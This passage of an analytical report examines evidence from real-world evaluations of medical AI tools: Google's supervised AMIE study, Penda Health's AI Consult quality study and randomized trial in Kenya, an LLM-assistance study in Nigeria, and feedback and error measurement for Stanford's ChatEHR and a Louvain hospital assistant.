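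The clinicians had another advantage, since they could read AMIE's conversation with the patient before making their own plans. The study therefore partly compared AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help, and it cannot show how well the doctors would have done without that help.

The team tried to hide who had written each plan. It used a language model to put all the plans into the same format and cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one. The raters still guessed the source in 84% of cases, and they guessed correctly in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Hiding the source worked less well than in the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues at the same hospital, where the scorers usually could not tell. Raters who recognised the software's style may have scored its plans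 higher or lower as a result.

The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the plans were equally good. Yesil notes that the study does not establish clinical equivalence or show that AMIE could make decisions alone. The reported p-value for appropriateness was 0.1. The team had corrected for five comparisons, which usually means multiplying each p-value by five. If the reported figure includes that correction, the original was about 0.02, and a larger study might well find a difference.

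### What doctors and patients thought

The patients' clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those, they had not had a chance to read the AMIE material, partly because AMIE was not connected to the hospital's record system and research staff had to email the transcripts. For the other 44, less than half of all visits, the clinicians found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 (75%), unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one.

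In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend more of the visit checking and discussing the patient's story instead of collecting it. Some found the process inefficient because the transcript didn't arrive when they usually prepared for visits, so they had to review the same patient twice.

Patients liked the conversations, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed better after they had seen the doctor. But fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors in the earlier tests had given higher ratings for trust. Simulations would not have revealed this problem, because an actor playing a patient has no private medical information at risk.

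### Does a supervised test show how AMIE would behave alone?

The supervising doctors kept their microphones off and rarely stepped in, so most of the transcripts show what AMIE writes without help. The Boston patients read AMIE's replies unedited, including its list of possible diagnoses. When doctors instead edit every draft before a patient sees it, nobody learns how patients would react to the original text.

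The study cannot show how people would use AMIE when nobody is watching. The patients knew that a physician could see their screens. The team acknowledges that this may have improved the results, because people behave differently under observation, and it probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can make a model's replies less safe. Supervisors also helped many patients get started, help that someone alone at home would not have.

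The debrief and the appointment removed most of the remaining risk. If AMIE had wrongly reassured a patient, the supervisor could have corrected the mistake within minutes, or a doctor could have done so within days. The good outcomes therefore came from AMIE and its supervisors together, and the study did not test what would happen if a hospital removed the supervisors.

The Boston data give little support for having doctors review only the conversations in which AMIE's confidence is low. Its confidence rose as the conversations went on, but higher confidence did not go with greater accuracy. When its early list was wrong, asking more questions generally did not help. This approach would therefore miss many of the cases that needed a doctor.

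Some other chatbots have looser supervision. Physicians rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. Google has tested a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but gives no medical advice, leaving a physician to review its proposed diagnosis and plan later. In a simulated study, this version did better than physicians and nurse practitioners who worked under the same restriction. One doctor could oversee more patients this way, but the doctor could not intervene during a chat if a patient described the early signs of a stroke.

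A hospital could reduce supervision in stages, from live observation to review within minutes and then within a day, and count the problems at each stage. It would also have to lift the patient exclusions in stages. Dropping both at once would make it hard to tell whether new problems came from the newly included patients or from the lack of a supervisor.

### Criticism and the next trial

The study had no control group. Everyone who took part used AMIE, so there is no way to know whether the visits went better, took less time or led to better diagnoses than they would have without it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge this and say the study does not support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over ordinary care. Yet the headline of Google's October announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), implies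 such a benefit. The support for it comes mainly from interviews in which doctors, who knew they were taking part in a study of a new tool, said they built rapport faster.

Live Well News also notes that the study took place at a single hospital and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Adam Rodman, a co-author, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. Members of the study team settled the final diagnoses and judged whether AMIE had found them. The accuracy figures would have been more convincing if an independent panel had done this. Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied the records for both large replay studies, is also an unusual place to test medical AI. Doctors at hospitals with less experience of such systems may use them differently.

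Few other studies can provide the missing evidence. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports a literature search up to August 2026, which found that the closest evaluations of medical chatbots with real patients were also supervised by physicians.

Google's next study should provide the missing comparison. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a trial with Included Health, a US health care provider, and said that the Boston study, which was still unfinished, had shown "strong indications of safety". Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. Random assignment could show whether AMIE improves care, and patients from across the country would be a better test than one Boston clinic. The more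 closely doctors supervise AMIE, the less the trial will show about how it performs alone. Google is also developing a version that can see and hear the patient, so if the trial uses the text version, its results may again describe a system the company is already replacing.

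## AI Consult in Kenya, from quality improvement to randomized trial

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health in Kenya, uses a language model to read the notes clinicians type during a visit and warns them when something looks wrong. Google had a doctor watch every conversation AMIE held with a patient, but AI Consult does not talk to patients. Because a clinician still makes every decision, Penda could test the tool on tens of thousands of visits, first in a quality improvement study and then in a randomized trial. In both studies, clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes, but neither study showed that their patients did better.

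### How the tool checks a consultation

Penda runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

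In the first version of AI Consult, from 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that officers might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. That is a serious weakness, because an officer who is confident and wrong will not ask for help. In January 2025 Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically:

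1. The officer fills in part of the electronic record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the officer moves on to another field, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name or contact details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good warnings.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
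4. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. If the officer changes the notes, the software checks them again.

Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

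Penda found some of the tool's faults only after officers began using it with patients. Replies became slow when many officers worked at once, and some alerts called for medical tests that the clinics did not have.

### The 2025 quality improvement study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the roll-out of this version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study included 106 clinicians and a reported 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

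| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits lowers the error rate by about seven percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, the raters must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

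The benefit depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach them and told each clinician how their handling of red alerts compared with that of their peers. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

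The raters judged clinicians' notes, and AI Consult makes notes longer by asking for missing details. By the end, a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult had already trained clinicians to work in ways that a language model rates highly.

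Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those seen by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek it (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

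Patients in the study had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on records without identifiers, but had not consented to this study specifically. The ethics committee accepted this because Penda was rolling out the tool anyway. Patients who had signed the form accounted for about 78% of eligible visits.

### Warnings that nobody saw

For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in silent mode, producing alerts they could not see. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the software had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen levels died early in the roll-out, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

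These cases illustrate the ethical problem of silent testing. Penda could have overridden silent mode for a short list of emergencies, such as chest pain with abnormal vital signs, with little effect on the study. Showing every red alert would have ended the comparison, because 45–50% of visits in the group without the tool triggered one.

### A trial with patients' consent

The randomized trial started on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and enrolled patients until 16 July. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 did not. Before the visit, each patient learned that clinicians would be using an AI tool and gave written consent. Patients did not know which group their officer was in. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 refused.

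Consent still affected who could take part. Research assistants excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, were too impaired to consent or could not take follow-up calls. Some of these patients were probably at the highest risk of dying or needing hospital care, so excluding them made an already rare outcome rarer.

An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool fell outside its scope.

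The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing their trial group. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements.

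| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The 344 missing from the table either dropped out of contact or saw more than one officer.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

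The two ratios can differ because the adjusted one compares patients within the same clinic. Suppose one clinic has healthier patients than another, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

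The tool helps at each clinic but looks harmful overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common.

The trial's groups were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other. The published results do not report failures by clinic, so this explanation is likely but not certain. The model also allows for differences between officers, which would reduce the influence of one or two officers with unusually many failures.

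The adjustment was part of the main analysis, so 0.77 deserves more weight than the raw comparison, but it still does not show a benefit. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which leaves out that the tool group had eight more failures. The estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it appears because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

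### Better notes, but alerts that officers did not follow

The family physicians also rated notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. More specific checks, including treatment of high blood pressure, did not show the same improvement. Antibiotics were used correctly for fever in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

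The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases, and in 701 of these the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

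If the panel was right, the trial tested good advice that officers often did not take. The first study included coaching, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial was therefore a fair test of how the tool would work in ordinary clinics, but it gives less evidence of what the advice could achieve if officers followed it. Requiring officers to obey every red alert would have tested the advice more directly, but it would also have exposed patients to the 4% of advice that was unsafe or inappropriate.

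The first study may also have narrowed the difference between the trial's groups. Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult until a few days earlier and could have remembered what they had learned from it.

### How many patients a clear answer would take

The trial's planners hoped to see treatment failure fall by half, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives these sample sizes:

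| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, half as common | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, a quarter less common | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Death or hospitalization, a fifth less common | 0.365% | 0.292% | 96,000 |

For the last row, the calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00364 + 0.00291) ÷ 0.00073², using rates with more decimal places than shown here. The result is so large because the formula divides by the square of the tiny difference between the rates.

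These figures do not account for the similarity between patients of the same officer. To allow for it, the planners multiplied their sample by 1.5, with about 90 patients per officer. The formula for this multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, so a multiplier of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.0056. A trial with k officers gives as much information as km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent patients. As m grows, this number approaches a limit of k ÷ ρ, which is about 18,000 for 103 officers.

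So even if Penda's officers enrolled patients for years, they could not supply the equivalent of the 192,000 independent patients needed to detect a one-fifth drop in deaths and hospitalizations. A trial would need well over 1,000 officers, unless patients of the same officer resemble each other less on these outcomes than they do on treatment failure.

Bilal Mateen, a trial author and chief AI officer at PATH, the trial's nonprofit sponsor, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 people would be enough to detect a meaningful difference. The formula gives roughly that total for a 23% fall in deaths and hospitalizations, without allowing for clustering. The team decided not to extend the trial.

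The small number of serious events also limits what the trial can show about safety. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can be "integrated safely into real clinical workflows". Reviewers did not attribute any death or hospitalization to the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio for these events was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial cannot exclude a near doubling of the odds.

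### Checking opinions against patients in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether good ratings for notes reliably went with better care in 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. According to the World Bank's page for the project, the model was GPT-4.

A community health worker questioned and examined the patient, wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading the model's comments. A doctor then carried out a new consultation with the same patient and provided the treatment. Afterwards, the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

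Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments. Whether the changes were improvements depended on who was judging:

| Judge | Result with the model's help |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Said it helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors reading the notes of 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
| Doctors who had treated the same 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 4 points, within chance |
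| Treating doctors, 450 patients | Plans with an error fell by 1 point from 64%, within chance |

The laboratory results were also disappointing. After the model's comments, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection, but only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests. Thirty of these would have been negative, so dropping them saved some money, but one would have been positive.

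It is unclear whether the treating doctors or the academic doctors were right. Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model prompted health workers to treat. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term danger better, while the treating doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else and would not take the pills. The laboratory tests were for three other conditions, so they cannot settle the question. The result shows that a panel reading notes can reach a different verdict from a doctor who has met the patient, and both Penda studies relied on such panels for their favourable findings.

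The health workers were also a weak safeguard against bad advice. Of all the model's recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

Abaluck and colleagues protected patients almost completely. Health workers did not tell patients what they thought was wrong, and no one used the model's advice to treat anybody. But every patient needed a second consultation, and the study provided no information on outcomes because no patient received the care in either plan. The health workers knew that a doctor would take over, so they may have made less effort than usual. In normal practice, they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so the results may not apply to Kenyan clinical officers, who are trained to handle such cases.

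### Was there still equipoise?

A critic of the Kenyan trial could object that Penda already had reason to think the tool worked. Its managers trusted the tool enough to give it to half their clinicians. The hidden alerts in the first study suggested that some patients had come to harm without it. At four cents a patient, the tool's cost was hardly a reason to withhold it from the control group.

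When PATH (2025) announced the trial in March 2025, the first study had not reported any results, and nobody knew whether the tool made patients healthier. Asked about the trial's effect on treatment failures, Mateen told GeekWire, "I don't know the answer yet." Records of the first version also gave grounds for concern. Agweyu and colleagues found that it had made harmful recommendations almost as often as it had removed a risk.

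There therefore seems to have been real equipoise about whether patients' health would improve, even if few people doubted that the notes would. The trial's unclear result suggests that it would have been a mistake to assume that fewer errors in the notes meant better health for patients.

Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world, but it is hard to say whether they should adopt it yet. Supporters can point to better notes, low cost and the fact that few clinics demand a trial of 200,000 people before adopting a checklist. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who was not involved, warns in Michigan Public's report that even approved AI can cause harm, so oversight has to continue. Clinics that adopt the tool on the present evidence are relying on a process measure instead of a patient outcome, which is easier to defend if they keep counting deaths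 and hospitalizations across all their patients.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Companies have an incentive to test new products in countries with weak regulation. Mateen told GeekWire that people in low- and middle-income countries face greater risks from AI because there is little oversight and little recourse if something goes wrong. Kenya's regulator, for example, decided not to oversee AI Consult.

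These patients may also have the most to gain. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, and a second opinion helps an officer working alone more than a doctor with specialists nearby. Language models are also trained mostly on text about wealthy health systems, so a trial in Boston would not show whether they give good advice in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues give the example of a model that flagged an oxygen level as abnormal although it was normal at Nairobi's altitude. If researchers avoided poorer countries, clinics there would have to use such tools without local evidence.

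A trial's fairness depends largely on who controls it and what its participants get afterwards. Kenyan researchers led the randomized trial with British colleagues, a Kenyan committee approved it, and Kenyan physicians judged the outcomes. The team has published the full instructions it gave the model, so other clinics can copy them. Those clinics would still have to pay OpenAI for the model, and negotiate with Penda and its software supplier to use the complete system. Penda is also a private urban network with unusually strong quality control, so the results may not carry over to rural public clinics, where the need is probably greater.

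### OpenAI's part in the two studies

OpenAI paid for the quality improvement study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI's announcement highlights the falls in diagnostic and treatment errors. The company had a commercial interest in a favourable result, but a chain of low-cost clinics would have struggled to find the money and technical help it supplied elsewhere.

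OpenAI was less involved in the randomized trial. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, though it had given Penda computing credits and advice during the tool's development. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. This trial also found better notes, so OpenAI's involvement alone is unlikely to have produced the first study's result. Both studies openly reported no clear benefit to patients.

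### A model replaced before the results appeared

*Nature Medicine* accepted the trial report in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled. By then OpenAI had put GPT-5.4 into its product for doctors, and GPT-4o was two years old. The researchers call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to reason better and filter unsafe advice more reliably.

A better model might well give fewer unsafe warnings. It might also persuade more officers to act, since Njeri says she finds the current advice helpful only about half the time. But the panel already considered 92% of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The larger problem was that officers did not follow it, which a newer model would not necessarily change. It also would not make deaths in primary care more common or easier to count. The findings about how officers respond to alerts will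 probably remain useful for longer than the estimate of 0.77.

Penda designed the software so that it can switch models easily. This lets patients benefit from better models, but each switch also makes results from the tested system less applicable to the one in use. A clinic could run the new model in silent mode beside the old one for a few weeks and have physicians review the cases where their warnings differ. That would cost far less than a new trial and would catch obvious failures, but not a small effect on patients' health.

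### Do officers learn from the tool or come to depend on it?

An officer who expects the software to catch mistakes may stop looking for them. The trial report raises this possibility and cites an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but the trial did not measure it. Twelve weeks is probably too short for skills to fade, and the officers had the tool throughout, so the software would have hidden any loss of skill as long as it kept working.

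The evidence from the first study suggests instead that officers learned from the tool. Among officers who had it, the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. In interviews about the first version of the tool, staff also told Obong'o and colleagues that they used it to learn.

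However, the software itself determined what counted as a red alert, so officers may have become better at medicine or only better at writing notes that did not trigger one. Either improvement could still be followed by a decline if officers first learn from the warnings and then begin to rely on them.

Penda could test this after a year or two by switching the tool back to silent mode for a random group of officers and comparing their work with that of officers who had never used it. Independent physicians would need to examine some of the same patients, as in Nigeria, because notes alone would not show what an officer had missed. Patients seen by the silent group would temporarily lose a safeguard, so the test would need its own ethical review and a rule for showing emergency warnings.

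## ChatEHR at Stanford and the scarcity of feedback from routine use

To evaluate AI Consult, Penda phoned patients after their visits and had physicians rate thousands of notes. A hospital that uses a language model routinely rarely has the staff to do either, so it relies on usage logs and on ratings that clinicians choose to leave. Stanford Health Care collects both for ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Clinicians have rated only 1.6% of its answers, and Stanford cannot tell from those ratings how good the other answers were.

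### A chat window in the patient's record

Stanford's first attempt, in January 2024, was a separate website called SecureGPT. Clinicians had to paste in text from the record, which limited its use for long histories. ChatEHR opens as a tab inside the EHR. The clinician chooses which kinds of data to load and from what period, then types a question, and the software sends the selected data and the question to the model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that most answers arrive in under 20 seconds and that the average cost per answer is $0.16.

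The pilot began with 15 users in January 2025, had 33 when Stanford University (2025) announced the tool that June, and ended with about 150. On 9 September 2025 Stanford opened ChatEHR to all its physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, about 7,000 people. They first had to watch a training video that told them to verify answers before relying on them for decisions. Over the next three months 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions, though only about 100 used the tool on a given day. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and more than 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

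Other hospitals can now buy similar tools. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reports that OpenAI began offering them to health care organisations in September 2026.

### Fixed tasks and open questions

Stanford also uses ChatEHR for seven fixed tasks, which it calls automations. Each applies the same instructions to a defined set of patients. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes one that reads clinical notes for signs of infection after surgery and passes possible cases to quality specialists.

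Each automation performs a fixed task, so Stanford's team can check the model's answers against ones that clinicians have agreed on. The team builds a reference set of real patients for each automation. Each case includes the part of the record the model will see, the instructions and the agreed answer. The team runs the model on this set before launch and again whenever the supplier updates or withdraws a model. It also re-extracts some of the records from time to time, in case a change elsewhere in the hospital's software has altered what the model receives.

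Staff then judge the output as part of their work. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions from an automation that looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For the infection automation, the target agreement rate is only 10%, because it is meant to flag too many patients rather than miss one. Agreement rates cover only flagged patients, so the hospital still needs the reference set to estimate how many patients the automations miss.

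Clinicians can ask anything in the chat window, so nobody can write out the correct answers in advance. Shah and colleagues sorted the questions into 849 groups of tasks. Summaries were the most common, at 30% of questions, followed by searches of the record, such as checking whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. Of the 20 most common tasks, only ten matched a task in MedHELM, Stanford's own benchmark. Even for those ten, a benchmark score would not show whether an answer about a particular patient was right.

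### Counting errors in 719 summaries

Stanford therefore checked a sample of the summaries after clinicians had received them. The team took 10% of the sessions from the first twelve weeks and found 719 summaries. A program then compared each one with the patient's record:

1. It cut the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record that were closest in meaning.
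3. A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether those pieces supported every clinical fact in the summary.
4. The model sorted the unsupported claims into hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Mentioning an operation that the record does not contain would be a hallucination. Giving a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5 would be an inaccuracy.

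The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. The pilot figures were similar, at 0.74 and 1.75. Human reviewers of the pilot's errors found that the model mostly confused the order of events, mixed up numbers, credited an action to the wrong person or misread the overall plan of care.

These counts are estimates and could be too high or too low. A true statement would count as a hallucination if the program failed to retrieve the page that supported it, which is a real possibility in a record of millions of words. The method also ignores omissions, and a summary that leaves out a drug allergy may be more dangerous than one that gets a date wrong. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's verdicts on individual claims. They also instructed the model to rate the worst harm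 each summary could cause, from none to death, but they published only the number of errors. Without the harm ratings, readers cannot tell whether the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary were mostly trivial or included some that could seriously harm patients.

### Who rates the answers

Unell and colleagues studied clinicians' ratings. Their paper does not name the system, but its dates, departments and authors match ChatEHR. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the logs recorded 74,729 interactions, and clinicians pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 1,196 of them. The team removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests of the system, which left 878 ratings.

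The people who rated answers were not representative of those who used the tool. Residents, doctors in specialist training, used it often but rarely rated it, supplying only 21 of the 878 ratings. Registered nurses rated much more readily and supplied 189. This affects the average because professions judge the answers differently. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Together they rejected ten of 50, or 20%. If each group had rated the same number of answers and rejected the same share as before, the figure would have been 46%.

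Over the whole period clinicians rejected 33% of the answers in the usable set, and in the last 19 weeks they rejected 39%. Suppose that 39% held for all 1,196 ratings, which would make 466 rejections. The remaining 73,533 answers have no rating at all. If clinicians were content with every one of them, the true rejection rate would be

466 ÷ 74,729 = 0.6%

If they would have rejected every one, it would be

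(466 + 73,533) ÷ 74,729 = 99.0%

Neither extreme is believable, but the ratings alone do not rule them out. To narrow the range, the hospital has to know how much more readily people rate an answer they dislike. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and the share of rejections among the ratings is r, the share among all answers is

r ÷ [r + k(1 − r)]

| How readily dissatisfied users rate | Share of all answers they would reject |
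|---|---|
| One-fifth as often as satisfied users | 76% |
| Equally often | 39% |
| 5 times as often | 11% |
| 30 times as often | 2% |

It is unclear which row describes Stanford. People often complain more readily than they praise, but a doctor in a hurry may close a bad answer and check the chart without reporting the problem.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how well statistical methods can correct this bias. They took a public set of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that grouped answers by topic reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when the researchers gave it rough information about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that information, the error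 was 22 to 33 points. They suggest estimating these response rates from the feedback channel, for example from the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. But that ratio also depends on how good the answers are, so a hospital cannot work out the response rates from it alone.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of rejections at Stanford rose from roughly 28% in the first three months to 39% afterwards. The answers may have become worse, or a more critical group may have started rating them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports the opposite trend for another assistant, with error reports falling from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December. It describes the fall as consistent with successful repairs. That may be right, but there were only 107 comments, and users who had stopped using the tool would also have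 stopped reporting errors.

The ratings also miss most of the errors that Stanford's own check found. Extrapolating from the sample suggests that clinicians received about 7,100 summaries in the first twelve weeks and that about 3,500 of these contained two or more unsupported claims. Over nearly the same period, the usable ratings included only about 125 rejections across all types of answers.

### Predicting a rejection before the model answers

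Unell and colleagues used the few ratings they had to train a logistic regression that estimates, before ChatEHR replies, how likely the user is to reject the answer. This simple statistical model calculates a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs, which are the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models will answer. The team trained it on the first eight weeks of ratings, chose its settings on the next four and tested it on the following 19, retraining it each week on the ratings received so far.

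The program assigned a higher risk to a question whose answer a clinician rejected than to one whose answer a clinician accepted 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 62% when it used only the wording of the question and 71.5% when it used everything except the wording. The wording therefore added little to the information about who was asking, where they worked and which model would reply.

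ChatEHR could use the program with a strict threshold to decline to answer when a rejection was very likely, or with a loose one to show a warning or run an extra check. Clinicians had rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the test period.

| Threshold | Answers flagged | Correctly flagged | Rejected answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 | 146 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 | 30 |
| Loose | 415 | 167 | 1 |

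The strict setting is usually right but misses 87% of the rejected answers. The loose setting catches all but one, but it flags 97% of all answers, and users would soon ignore such frequent warnings. The middle setting is more useful, though nearly half of its warnings would be false.

Bias in the ratings also affects the program. It was trained only on questions that users rated, and nobody can test it on the others. It predicts dissatisfaction, so it would not flag a fluent but wrong summary that users tend to like. If the hospital used it to withhold answers, a case manager might get no reply to a question that ChatEHR would answer for a nurse practitioner, because case managers have rejected more answers.

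### Louvain after the pilot

The University of Louvain's hospital in Brussels, Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, had a similar experience with a different model. Its assistant runs Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on the hospital's own computers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with volunteers, followed by five months of use across the hospital.

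| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | under 1% |
| Positive ratings | 53% | 47% |

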